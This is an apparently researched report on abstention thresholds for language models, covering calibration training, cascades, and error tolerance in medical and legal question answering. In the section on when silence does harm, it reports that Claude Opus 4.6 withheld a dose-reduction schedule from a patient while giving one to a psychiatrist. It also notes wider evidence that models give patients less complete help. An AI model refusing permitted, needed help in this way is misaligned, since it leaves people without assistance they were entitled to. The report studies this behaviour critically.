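The shortfall of 9.0 at 4B is probably an artefact of the measure, which sets accuracy to zero when a model answers nothing. A model that gave no answers at t = 0.9 and met every other target would have a shortfall of 90 points at one threshold in ten, or exactly 9.0 on average. This artefact probably explains why RLEC, which scores lower at 4B, seems to meet its targets much more closely.

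The smaller RLCR model has this exact figure on four of the benchmarks. One of them is GSM8K, where it gets 93% right when it answers everything, so overconfidence can't be the cause. It almost certainly never stated a confidence of 0.9 or more, so an operator who sets t = 0.9 would get no answers at all. That is a fault, but one of too much caution rather than too many wrong answers. Without that threshold, RLCR's shortfall would be close to zero.

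At 30B, RLEC is better on both measures, mainly because of two factual benchmarks. It scored −0.132 on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with −0.311 for RLCR, and −0.015 on AA-Omniscience, compared with −0.173. The two methods had nearly the same shortfall on SimpleQA-Verified, so RLEC probably scored higher there by answering less often, not by better choosing which questions to answer. Never answering would have scored higher than both methods on these two benchmarks. RLCR scored higher than RLEC on four of the other six.

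The risk-coverage curves for the 30B models are also similar. RLEC's is slightly better when all the questions are pooled, and RLCR's is slightly better when each benchmark counts equally. RLEC can reach lower coverage, which suits very cautious users.

RLEC also allows finer adjustment, because the RLCR model's confidence scores all had only one decimal place. An operator could reach intermediate coverage levels with RLCR by showing a random share of the answers with the same score, but this wouldn't identify the better answers.

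### An external threshold against an instruction to abstain

Moon compared an external threshold with the prompt line that names "I abstain" as a possible reply. The line acts much like a fixed policy, though it isn't trained, because coverage hardly changes with the stated threshold. The external threshold used P(True), recalibrated on labels from the same set of 500 questions. The table shows the gain over always abstaining, in points per question under the credit version.

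| t | Coverage, prompt line | Coverage, external | Selective accuracy, prompt line | Selective accuracy, external | Gain, prompt line | Gain, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

At t = 0.5, the external threshold was clearly better, and it outperformed for all 12 models. The difference at t = 0.75 could be due to chance. At t = 0.9, the external threshold was slightly better, but grading about three replies per model differently would erase the difference.

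The advantage at 0.5 probably came from answering more questions. When Moon used P(True) to select as many answers as the model gave with the prompt line, the selected answers were only 2 to 4 points more accurate, and each difference could be due to chance. A prompt line that produces 7% coverage suits a user who needs very reliable answers, but for everyone else it withholds most of what the model could answer correctly. A perfect score, which would show every correct answer and no wrong ones, would have gained 0.237 at t = 0.5, more than twice what the external threshold gained.

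With labels from TriviaQA and test questions from PopQA, however, the external threshold did worse than the prompt line at t = 0.75.

Moon's OLMo 3, fine-tuned to decide when to abstain, can be compared with external thresholds. At t = 0.5, a value in its training examples, it scored about 60% as much as an external threshold on P(True) (95% interval 34% to 92%). One possible reason is that the model had to decide before writing an answer, while P(True) is computed from a finished one. The model came much closer to an external threshold on P(IK), which is also computed before the answer. Models that reason first and abstain at the end, like those trained on MATH, don't have to decide this early.

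### Cascades

A developer who has trained several fixed models can combine them in a cascade. The software sends each question to the most cautious model first. If that model answers, the user gets the answer. If it abstains, the question goes to the next most cautious model, and so on.

Mohamadi and colleagues built a cascade from their five models, in the order λ = 10, 5, 2, 1, 0. On the Knights and Knaves puzzles, it got 88.1% right with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle. On MATH, an operator can stop the cascade after any model, which gives five operating points. The last column shows the accuracy of the answers each new model added, calculated from the other figures.

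| Last model queried | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average queries | Accuracy of added answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 10 | 62.85% | 2.75% | 34.39% | 1.00 | 96% |
| λ = 5 | 82.62% | 5.37% | 12.01% | 1.34 | 88% |
| λ = 2 | 86.69% | 6.23% | 7.08% | 1.46 | 83% |
| λ = 1 | 88.54% | 6.86% | 4.60% | 1.53 | 75% |
| λ = 0 | 89.97% | 9.96% | 0.07% | 1.58 | 32% |

The cascade turns five fixed policies into a confidence score with five levels. Answers from the first model are right 96% of the time, and answers that only the last model would give are usually wrong. An operator who wants each answer to have at least an 80% chance of being right can stop after the λ = 2 model, and can change the stopping point later without retraining.

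For a single penalty, however, the cascade is hardly better than one model. The λ = 5 model on its own gets 81.81% right and 5.23% wrong with one query. Putting the λ = 10 model in front of it adds 0.8 right answers and 0.1 wrong ones per 100 problems, and takes a third more queries. The cascade's main benefits are that users can choose where to stop and can see which model gave each answer.

The full cascade uses fewer queries than majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers from the λ = 0 model, but it isn't more accurate. The cascade got 89.97% right with an average of 1.58 queries, while voting got 90.20% with four samples and 91.05% with 16. Mohamadi and colleagues didn't test whether agreement among those samples would work better than the cascade as a confidence score.

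In another test, the same model was asked again whenever it abstained. On the puzzles, allowing the λ = 1 model up to 64 attempts raised its right answers from 77.5% to 92.5%, cut abstention from 19.5% to 0.5%, and raised wrong answers from about 3% to 7%. About four in five of the added answers were right, which is a net gain at λ = 1 but a net loss at λ = 5. Users who press a "try again" button have the same effect, even when the threshold is trained into the weights.

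### Choosing an arrangement

The table compares the four basic arrangements from an operator's point of view.

| | Fixed policy | Threshold stated to an ordinary model | Threshold-conditioned model | External threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | Only to measure errors | Only to measure errors | Only to measure errors | About 200 to recalibrate in Moon's test, often more for a guarantee |
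| Extra queries | None | None | None | None for stated confidence, one short query for P(True), several for agreement among samples |
| Access needed | Text | Text | Text, from a model with this training | Text or token probabilities, depending on the score |
| Changing the threshold | Retrain or switch models | Edit the prompt, often with little effect | Edit the prompt | Change one number |
| New kinds of question | Coverage and accuracy can both shift | Unreliable even on familiar questions | Can miss its targets badly | The cut-off may need new labels |
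| Who can change it | Whoever can retrain the model | Whoever writes the prompt | Whoever writes the prompt | Whoever runs the software |
| Ways around it | Asking again | Asking again, or other wording in the prompt | Asking again, or other wording in the prompt | Asking again, or using the model without the software |

A cascade needs no labels to run, but someone has to train and host several models.

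Mohamadi and colleagues' medical models show how a fixed policy can behave on a new kind of question. Their training questions, from MedMCQA, are mostly short recall questions, while the test questions, from MedQA, describe patients at length. The λ = 5 model's selective accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 85.7%, still above the 83% it needed, but it answered just 6% of the MedQA questions. The λ = 1 model's coverage rose from 54% to 76%, while its selective accuracy fell from 59.3% to 56.6%. The λ = 10 model was no use on either set because it abstained on more than 99% of the questions.

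Moon's external threshold did much worse when moved from TriviaQA to PopQA, but this doesn't show that fixed policies transfer better. The medical models' new question set was no harder than the old one (the λ = 0 model got 52.5% right on MedQA and 50.1% on MedMCQA), and both sets were multiple-choice medical exams. A fair test would move a fixed policy and an external threshold between the same two sets of questions.

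None of the studies cited here includes that test or compares separately trained models with RLEC or with a confidence score recalibrated on labelled questions. A second training run might reverse the smaller differences between RLEC and RLCR. The largest gap in the evidence concerns frontier models in real deployments. The models in these comparisons had at most 32 billion parameters and answered benchmark questions with known answers. Nobody has measured whether a fixed or an adjustable threshold is better for users at a hospital or law firm, who can rephrase questions, check answers or give up on a system that abstains too often.

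## Acceptable error in clinical question answering

One standard for acceptable error in medicine requires a system to be right at least as often as a clinician. A more lenient one compares it with whatever the patient would otherwise consult, such as a search engine or a relative. A third limits the chance of serious harm, regardless of the alternatives.

These standards lead to different thresholds. Suppose a patient who gets an abstention turns to another source, which is right with probability r and costs k points in time and effort. If a wrong answer does equal harm whichever source it comes from, the system should answer when its probability of being right is above

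t = r − k/(1 + λ)

The error penalty λ has little effect here because the patient risks a wrong answer whether the model answers or abstains. If the other source is easy to reach, the threshold is close to that source's accuracy. A harm bound instead depends on how dangerous wrong answers are. The table applies invented figures for each standard to the earlier 100-question example.

| Standard | Assumption | Threshold | Questions answered |
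|---|---|---|---|
| As good as a clinician | The clinician is right 90% of the time | 0.9 | 20 |
| As good as a web search | The search gives the right answer 50% of the time | 0.5 | 70 |
| At most a 1 in 1,000 chance of severe harm per answer | One wrong answer in 20 causes severe harm | 0.98 | 0 |

Real systems can also pass one standard and fail another. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 cases in which a generalist doctor had asked a specialist for written advice. The 2026 version covers 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before they answer. Following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

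Many of the systems also scored higher than generalist physicians who had AI help. By these measures, every system was safer than no advice and many compared well with a clinician, but none would meet a limit of one severe harm per 100 cases. (The figures are expert ratings of possible harm, not records of what happened to patients.)

Clinicians' error rates also vary by task. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) cites error rates of 3–6% for people reading general X-rays and 10–14% for those grading knee osteoarthritis. Matching human accuracy within one radiology department could therefore mean anything from 86% to 97%, depending on the task.

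Comparing a system with a patient's other options requires testing it with patients. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) cites a randomized trial by Bean and colleagues in which people who used a language model did no better than a control group, although the models alone identified 94.9% of the conditions. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), Draelos and colleagues found that between 5% and 13% of the responses from four older models to 222 patient questions were unsafe.

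### The treatment threshold

Doctors face a similar choice when they consider treating a disease they haven't confirmed. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how likely the disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If the probability of disease is p, treatment is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means

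p > H/(H + B)

This threshold equals λ/(1 + λ), where λ = H/B. For a question-answering system, B is how much better a right answer is for the patient than an abstention, and H is how much worse a wrong answer is.

Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant gets two questions and is 90% confident in its answer to each. One customer asks whether to take an allergy tablet with food. A right answer saves a phone call and gains 1 point, while a wrong one causes a mild stomach upset and loses 1 point. The threshold for answering is therefore 0.5, and answering gains 0.8 points on average. Another customer asks how much fever medicine to give a toddler. A right answer again saves a phone call and gains 1 point, but a wrong one could lead to an overdose and loses 49 points. The threshold is therefore 0.98, and answering loses 4 points on average.

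Now suppose the second customer can't reach anyone until morning, and the child needs the medicine tonight. The drug and the danger of an overdose are the same, but the customer no longer has the alternative that made abstaining safe. If a right answer is now worth 12 points, the threshold falls to 49/61, or about 0.80, and the same answer with 90% confidence is worth giving.

The confidence threshold for answering can be very low in a life-threatening emergency. Someone whose throat is swelling after a bee sting might ask whether to use an adrenaline injector. Failing to inject during a severe reaction can be fatal, while an unnecessary injection usually does much less harm. If the benefit of injecting during a severe reaction is 20 times the harm of an unnecessary injection, the assistant should advise injecting whenever the probability of a severe reaction is above about 5%. A rule requiring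 95% confidence for every medical answer would make the assistant abstain in most such cases.

Pauker and Kassirer also considered a doctor who can order a test first, which leads to two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. In the pharmacy, the equivalent of a test is a pharmacist checking the answer before the customer sees it. Suppose a check lowers the score by 0.1 points and catches every error. For the original dose question, checking is better than abstaining if the answer has more than a 10% chance of being right, and showing the answer unchecked is better than checking only if that chance is above 99.8%. Nearly every dose answer should therefore go to the pharmacist, including many that a single threshold of 0.98 would have withheld.

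### Stated tolerance and actual reliance

Some researchers have asked people what error rate they would accept. In February 2022, Lenskjold and colleagues surveyed staff at a Copenhagen radiology department that had begun using an AI tool to diagnose knee osteoarthritis. The tool had misclassified its first patient. The researchers asked the staff, who included secretaries as well as radiologists, how often it would be acceptable for people to make mistakes in this task, and then how often it would be acceptable for AI.

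On average, the 44 participants in the analysis accepted an error rate of 11.3% from people and 6.8% from AI. The researchers excluded a 45th participant, who accepted 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that participant would have raised the averages to 11.7% and 8.4% and narrowed the gap.

In an earlier test, the tool made errors 13% of the time, about as often as human readers. That is almost twice the rate the staff accepted from AI, but only slightly above the rate they accepted from people. Lenskjold and colleagues conclude that AI doesn't necessarily need a lower error rate than people, especially if it relieves an understaffed department. The survey left out the possible drawbacks of a lower error rate, such as more abstentions or longer waits.

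Patients seem to make the same distinction. In a Swedish interview study, *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, participants were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI, and most expected healthcare technology to make no mistakes. A survey of 3,086 people in Germany, *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, found a related pattern outside medicine. Respondents underestimated how many errors algorithms made, and were willing to accept even fewer than they estimated.

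Two of the Swedish women gave a stronger reason for being strict with AI. They pointed out that its errors are systematic, so one fault could affect many patients, whereas a radiologist having a bad day might miss only a few cancers. This is a good reason to measure error rates separately for each kind of patient, but it doesn't show that the average rate must be lower than a radiologist's.

People's stated tolerance for error may not match how they use a system. Wu and colleagues gave 101 generalist physicians six cases each from their benchmark and let them consult GPT-5.4 on two. The physicians wrote better plans with it than with conventional resources, but they often left out appropriate recommendations it had made. Those who used it averaged only 1.8 messages per case. If the physicians had added all of its recommendations to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher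 than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's.

*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* uses existing data about how people rely on AI to simulate how often clinicians would accept an AI's recommendations. The simulation predicts that they would rely on it too much. Raising the AI's accuracy from 50% to 90% increased predicted reliance by only about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the 50%-accurate AI, the predicted error rate on complex tasks was 41% for a clinician with no experience and 34% for one with ten years' experience.

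No clinicians took part in that simulation. But if reliance changes so little with accuracy, people who say they would accept only 7% errors may keep using a system that makes many more, so an operator can't count on users to enforce the limit they asked for.

### How models abstain on medical questions

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models abstain when a medical question lacks an essential fact. It uses multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams, and AMBOSS, a private set of clinical reasoning questions. Each question has four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with an essential fact removed, and one with both changes.

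None of the four GPT models ever abstained on AMBOSS. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4.1 got 82% of the original questions right. With a key fact missing and abstention available, it got 65% right. At that accuracy, answering scores better than abstaining if the error penalty (λ) is below about 1.9, so always answering is defensible for a low-stakes quiz. At λ = 9, it would lose 246 points per 100 questions. The prompt asked for the correct answer and stated no penalty for errors, so the models had no instruction about how cautious to be.

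Some smaller open models abstained much more. Qwen2.5-7B got 46% of the original questions right when it had to answer. With the option to abstain, it got 25% right and 19% wrong and abstained on the other 56%. Its selective accuracy rose to 57%, still far too low for clinical use. Phi-4, which was more accurate, abstained on only 2%.

Human annotators also judged 49 questions with missing facts, using results from the Qwen models. The model abstained on 5 of the 38 questions for which they thought abstention was appropriate (13%) and on 2 of the other 11 (18%). Machcha and colleagues say that the model rarely abstained unnecessarily, but this small sample shows no sign that it abstained more often when abstention was appropriate.

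The same study measured uncertainty with a conformal method, which gives a set of options that should contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. An operator could show the answer when the set has a single option and abstain when it has several. As with the error limits described earlier, the answers shown could still be right less than 90% of the time.

Sets can also meet the guarantee without being useful. After step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1 nano's sets averaged 5.71 options, and adding an abstention option raised the average by exactly one, so each set evidently included every option on the list. GPT-4.1's sets averaged 2.4 options without reasoning and 5.1 with it, although reasoning made the model more accurate.

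A likely cause is that, after reasoning to an answer, a model gives that option nearly all the probability, even when it is wrong. GPT-4.1 was wrong on 18% of the questions, so a method that must include the right option 90% of the time has to include options with almost no probability.

Training can produce more selective abstention. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25,600 questions from MedMCQA with "I don't know" as a fifth option, and tested it on MedQA, which has longer patient descriptions. The table gives results per 100 MedQA questions, and the last column gives each model's score under the penalty used in its training.

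| Penalty λ | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 0 | 52.5% | 52.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 42.8 | 32.8 | 24.4 | 56.6% | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 18.9 | 7.1 | 74.0 | 72.8% | 4.8 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 94.4 | 85.7% | 0.8 |

The λ = 5 model answered more than half the time on only 44 of the 1,273 questions. The selection was good, since the published figures imply that the λ = 0 model got well over 90% of those 44 right. But a user with a penalty of λ = 5 gains less than one point per 100 questions compared with having no system.

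Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which implies a threshold of 0.99. Their small model already abstained on almost everything when trained with λ = 10, so it would be useless at λ = 100. Larger models have more medical knowledge and could answer more questions at the same threshold. Stating a higher penalty in the prompt is unlikely to help by itself. Before the penalty training, raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 lowered the small model's abstention rate on MedMCQA from 6.6% to 5.9%.

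### When silence does harm

These tests give an abstention 0 points, as if abstaining left the patient no worse off. For each case in the NOHARM benchmark, experts rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. The benchmark counts recommending a harmful action as an error of commission, but it also counts leaving out a needed action as an error of omission. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

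That share may be somewhat too high. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the reply only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The 37% figure for doing nothing also assumes that nobody else helps. A doctor who gets an abstention can still write to the specialist, so abstaining would do less harm than this unless specialists are hard to reach.

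An incomplete answer can be more dangerous than an abstention because, as Wu and colleagues point out, it looks just like a complete one. An abstention at least gives the patient a reason to ask someone else.

In 54 of the 60 scenarios Gringras wrote, caution could itself put someone at risk. In one of these, a patient has taken alprazolam, a sedative, three times a day for three years and has ten days of pills left. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, a new one has no appointments for six weeks, and the family doctor won't prescribe the drug. The patient asks for a schedule for reducing the dose.

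Claude Opus 4.6 withheld the schedule in all five of its graded replies to the patient. When a psychiatrist asked about the same situation, it gave one in all five replies. This was refusal in the sense used here, since the model had the information, but it left the patient without a schedule, as an abstention would have. Gringras attributes such behaviour to training that penalises harmful statements but hardly penalises harmful omissions, and compares it with defensive medicine, which 93% of 824 physicians in a 2005 survey said they practised.

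The patient still got a partial answer. All five replies warned against stopping suddenly, listed signs that needed emergency care, and suggested places to get a temporary prescription. Gringras's reference answer acknowledges that ten days is too short for a safe reduction, so the most useful help may have been a way to get more medication.

Graders disagreed sharply about whether replies like this are good enough. Claude Opus 4.6, following a detailed protocol, found some omission harm in 551 responses across the benchmark, but Gemini 3 Flash, using a simpler rubric, found none in 477 of those. The simpler rubric caps the harm score at low for any refusal that directs the user to help they can get. Two physicians who used the simpler rubric agreed with Gemini about as closely as with each other, or more closely.

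Both graders found that models gave less complete help to patients than to doctors. The average gap on the scale from 0 to 4 was 0.38 points with the detailed protocol and 0.22 with the simpler rubric. The scenarios were designed to provoke excessive caution, so these figures don't show how often such caution occurs in ordinary use.

### Abstaining, referring and escalating

An invented example shows how the choice of reply can matter more than the threshold. Suppose 100 people describe a new chest pain, and 10 of them need emergency care. A missed emergency loses 100 points and an unnecessary hospital trip loses 2. The system can classify each person as needing emergency care or not, and it is right for 80% of those who need it and 80% of those who don't.

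| Reply | Emergencies missed | Unnecessary trips | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own judgment | 2 | 18 | −236 |
| "I don't know", after which half go to hospital | 5 | 45 | −590 |
| Everyone should go to hospital, and everyone does | 0 | 90 | −180 |
| Everyone should go to hospital, but 30% ignore the advice | 3 | 63 | −426 |

A threshold of t = 0.9 would replace the system's judgment with the worst reply in the table. Telling everyone to go to hospital is best if they all go, and it doesn't require the system to know what is wrong with anyone. This advice also follows from Pauker and Kassirer's formula, which gives a threshold of about 2% for these losses. Even among the people whom the system would tell to stay at home, the proportion who need emergency care is above that threshold, at 2.7%.

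The last row shows the weakness of sending everyone to hospital. If people have seen so many warnings that 30% of them ignore this one, the system's own judgment does better. A system that adds "see a doctor" to every reply may therefore make its urgent referrals less effective. (Full emergency departments would also raise the cost of each unnecessary trip.)

A referral only helps if the patient can use it. In the alprazolam case, "see a psychiatrist" would have been useless, but suggesting that the patient ask a pharmacist for an emergency supply might have helped. With escalation, the system avoids this problem by passing the question to a nurse or doctor itself. This takes staff time, so an operator might reserve it for questions between Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds.

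Asking for more information is often better than abstaining. The annotators in Machcha and colleagues' study counted abstention as appropriate when a clinician would defer, ask for more information or order tests, so on most of the questions they judged, a good doctor might well have asked another question. A system can't earn credit for doing the same on a benchmark that only lets it answer or abstain.

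When a question is not urgent and the patient has a reliable alternative, simply abstaining is usually safe. If delay could be dangerous, the system should still give the urgent advice it is sure of, state clearly what it doesn't know, and direct the patient to help they can reach. An operator can use a high threshold for the diagnosis or dose and a much lower one for the warning.

### What regulators require

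Neither the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, nor the EU's rules for medical devices sets a numerical limit on errors. The US law behind the FDA's guidance exempts software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it supports health professionals and lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify.

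The exemption depends on clinicians catching the software's mistakes. A clinician who reviews the basis for a recommendation can spot bad advice but is less likely to notice missing advice, and omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible and to show that the benefits to patients justify the remaining risks. Whether it covers a chatbot depends on the medical purpose the manufacturer intends. The EU's AI Act will also require high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and will require providers to state that level in the instructions.

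A single legal limit would be hard to justify because the right threshold differs so much between a question about food and one about a toddler's dose. Regulators could instead require developers to report harm from both bad and missing advice. Wu and colleagues expect that tests like theirs may become a standard part of approval for decision-support software. Until then, the developer or operator has to choose the limit, and showing that a system meets a strict one can take hundreds or thousands of graded answers.

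## Error tolerance in legal work and everyday use

A legal research tool can cite a case that doesn't exist, misdescribe a real one, or leave out a case that matters. A lawyer can identify an invented citation in seconds, but may have to read a whole judgment to find a misdescription, and may never notice that a case is missing.

One document in an English housing dispute contained two of these errors. In *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court found that a barrister's written grounds cited a nonexistent case, *El Gendi*. The grounds also stated that the Housing Act requires councils to provide temporary accommodation during a review, when the Act only says that they may. The citation number given for *El Gendi* was real but belonged to a dispute about a charity's business rates, so software that checked only the number would have found a match.

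### A threshold for each kind of error

Software can catch most invented citations before anyone reads them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. The tool doesn't check whether a case supports the point it's cited for, which still takes a careful reading. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a real case cited for the wrong point will also pass a search in a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned a decision.

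In the earlier formula for users who check answers, the abstention threshold depends on the error penalty λ, the cost k of a check and the share d of errors that the check catches.

Court fines give a rough guide to the penalty λ. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 158 US cases in which a lawyer's AI errors led to a fine or fee award, with a median of $3,000. If a right answer saves $150 of a lawyer's time, λ is 20. This could be too high because most errors never lead to a fine, or too low because it leaves out the harm to the client. The costs and catch rates in the table are invented.

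| Error | Check | Cost k | Share caught d | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | None | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Invented citation | Database lookup | 0.01 | 99% | 0.18 |
| Misdescribed case | Reading the case | 0.3 | 90% | 0.77 |

A tool that reliably looks up citations can propose ones it is quite unsure of, but it should be much more confident before stating what a case decided.

Abstention can worsen the problem of missing cases. Suppose a tool finds a judgment that might defeat the lawyer's argument, but is only 10% confident that it applies. If the tool leaves it out, the lawyer sees a list that looks complete. If finding such a judgment adds 10 points and reading a case subtracts 0.3, the tool should list any case with more than a 3% chance of being relevant. Declining the whole question would do less damage than silently dropping the case, because the lawyer would at least know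 to search elsewhere.

A low threshold can't recover a case the tool never found. Alex Smith of the software company iManage told the Law Gazette that AI models may not have access to all the relevant case law, because they depend on what has been indexed and published.

### How often legal tools are wrong

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) reported the first preregistered test of commercial AI tools for legal research. A LexisNexis tool and two from Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, although LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" citations. All three look up documents before answering, and they did better than GPT-4 used as a general chatbot. These products are now more than two years old.

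Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* counts a response as a hallucination if it gets the law or the facts wrong, or if it describes the law correctly but cites a source that doesn't support it. The paper suggests that an unsupportive citation might be even more harmful than an invented case. It counts incomplete answers separately, so a tool could reduce its hallucination rate by answering less.

Vals AI, a benchmarking company, released a later test in October 2025. It used 200 questions about US law, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. In figures republished by Xira, the lawyers were 71% accurate, ChatGPT was 80% accurate, and three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) scored 79% to 81%. The market leaders were absent, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part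 but kept its results private. The published scores may therefore overstate the accuracy of legal AI as a whole.

These systems rarely abstained. Alexi reported in a Business Wire press release that it responded to 99% of the questions and that ChatGPT failed to respond four times as often, or on about 4% of them. Alexi therefore gave about 19 inaccurate answers per 100 questions. If all of them were harmful, relying on its answers without checking would be worse than having no tool for anyone whose penalty λ is above about 4. The limit for the lawyers' own research would be about 2.4, assuming they answered every question, so a high penalty is a reason to check human work too.

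Testing accuracy on separate questions also misses faults that appear only in a whole document. Hicks describes research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A confidence score for each citation would not reveal a dropped argument.

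### The duty to check

In *Ayinde*, the High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them to advise clients or argue in court. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it would if they relied on a trainee's work. A lawyer who files false citations can expect to be referred to the regulator in most cases and prosecuted in the worst.

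The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) sets no acceptable error rate for generative AI (GAI). As Vaquill quotes it, the amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a recent change to one US state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. That covers invented and misdescribed cases, but not missing ones. English solicitors must tell the court about relevant cases they know of. This duty doesn't cover a case that neither they nor their tool found, though they also have a general duty to be competent.

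Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives the total as 2,334 in late November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and doesn't think the total is very large.

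The recent counts may still rise, because cases can be added late. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712 in late December 2025, so Charlotin has probably added more than 200 older cases since then. A falling count would still be good news, because AI use in filings is now common. Stanford researchers found signs of it in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.

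The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it includes only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, which favours errors that are easy to notice. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that the company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors and found that 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. Omitted authorities hardly appear, though they could be common.

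### Lawyers and people without one

Hicks notes that most of the cases in the database involve people representing themselves, while more than 800 involve lawyers. Lawyers have to check a tool's answers and are trained to do so, but a lower threshold suits them only if they actually check. By the figures above, a lawyer who reads every case needs a threshold of 0.77 for descriptions of cases, while a person who can't judge what a case decided needs 0.95.

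This only works if lawyers check the cases. Suppose they read half of them and catch 90% of the errors in those. The average cost of checking is then 0.15 and the share of errors caught is 45%, so the threshold rises to 0.93, almost as high as for someone who checks nothing. The 800 cases show that some lawyers don't check, but not how many. An operator could measure this by recording how often its users open the cases the tool cites.

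The difference between lawyers and other users also applies only to some errors. If the software automatically checks citations against a database, it catches invented ones just as well for a tenant as for a barrister, so both can have the 0.18 threshold.

The needs of people without lawyers may also justify a lower threshold, since many can't afford one and an abstention may leave them with no help at all. If a right answer is worth 5 points to them instead of 1, the threshold without checks falls from 0.95 to 0.80. However, the benefit may be smaller than this assumes. Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* describes two unpublished papers on US civil courts, which found large increases in filings by self-represented people using AI but no apparent change in their low win rates. An Australian tribunal ordered a former supermarket worker to pay 1,230 Australian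 dollars in costs after he relied on AI-generated arguments for a hopeless claim.

### Film titles and half-remembered names

Someone trying to remember the title of a film can often recognise it on sight. A wrong suggestion wastes a few seconds, and an abstention leaves the person where they started. Answering at 40% confidence is reasonable if λ is below two thirds, and a value that low seems fair for a question like this.

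If the person can recognize whether a title is right, the same answer can be justified at a higher penalty. Suppose λ is 2, reading the suggestion subtracts 0.05 points, and the person spots 80% of wrong titles. The threshold is then 0.32, compared with 0.67 for someone who would believe any title. The model could also offer three titles with 40%, 25% and 15% chances of being right, which gives the person an 80% chance of seeing the right one.

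Not every everyday question tolerates this much error. Someone who asks what a wild mushroom is before cooking it can't recognise a wrong answer, and may be badly harmed by one.

### What AA-Omniscience rewards

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer without search or other tools. The prompt tells them to say so if they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. The main score is

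100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

The index gives no points for abstentions or partly correct answers and deducts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which implies λ = 1 and t = 0.5. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point per error. This would lower the threshold to one third, closer to what is suitable for a question about a film.

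The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, defined as

wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate here is the share of the questions a model doesn't get right that it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. In the earlier 100-question example, the model with no threshold gets 64 questions right but has a hallucination rate of 100%, because it answers the other 36 wrongly. With t = 0.75, it gets 43 right and 7 wrong and abstains on 50. Its hallucination rate is then 7/57, or 12%, while 14% of its answers are wrong. The rates that Magesh and Surani measured for legal tools use a different definition, so they can't be compared with these.

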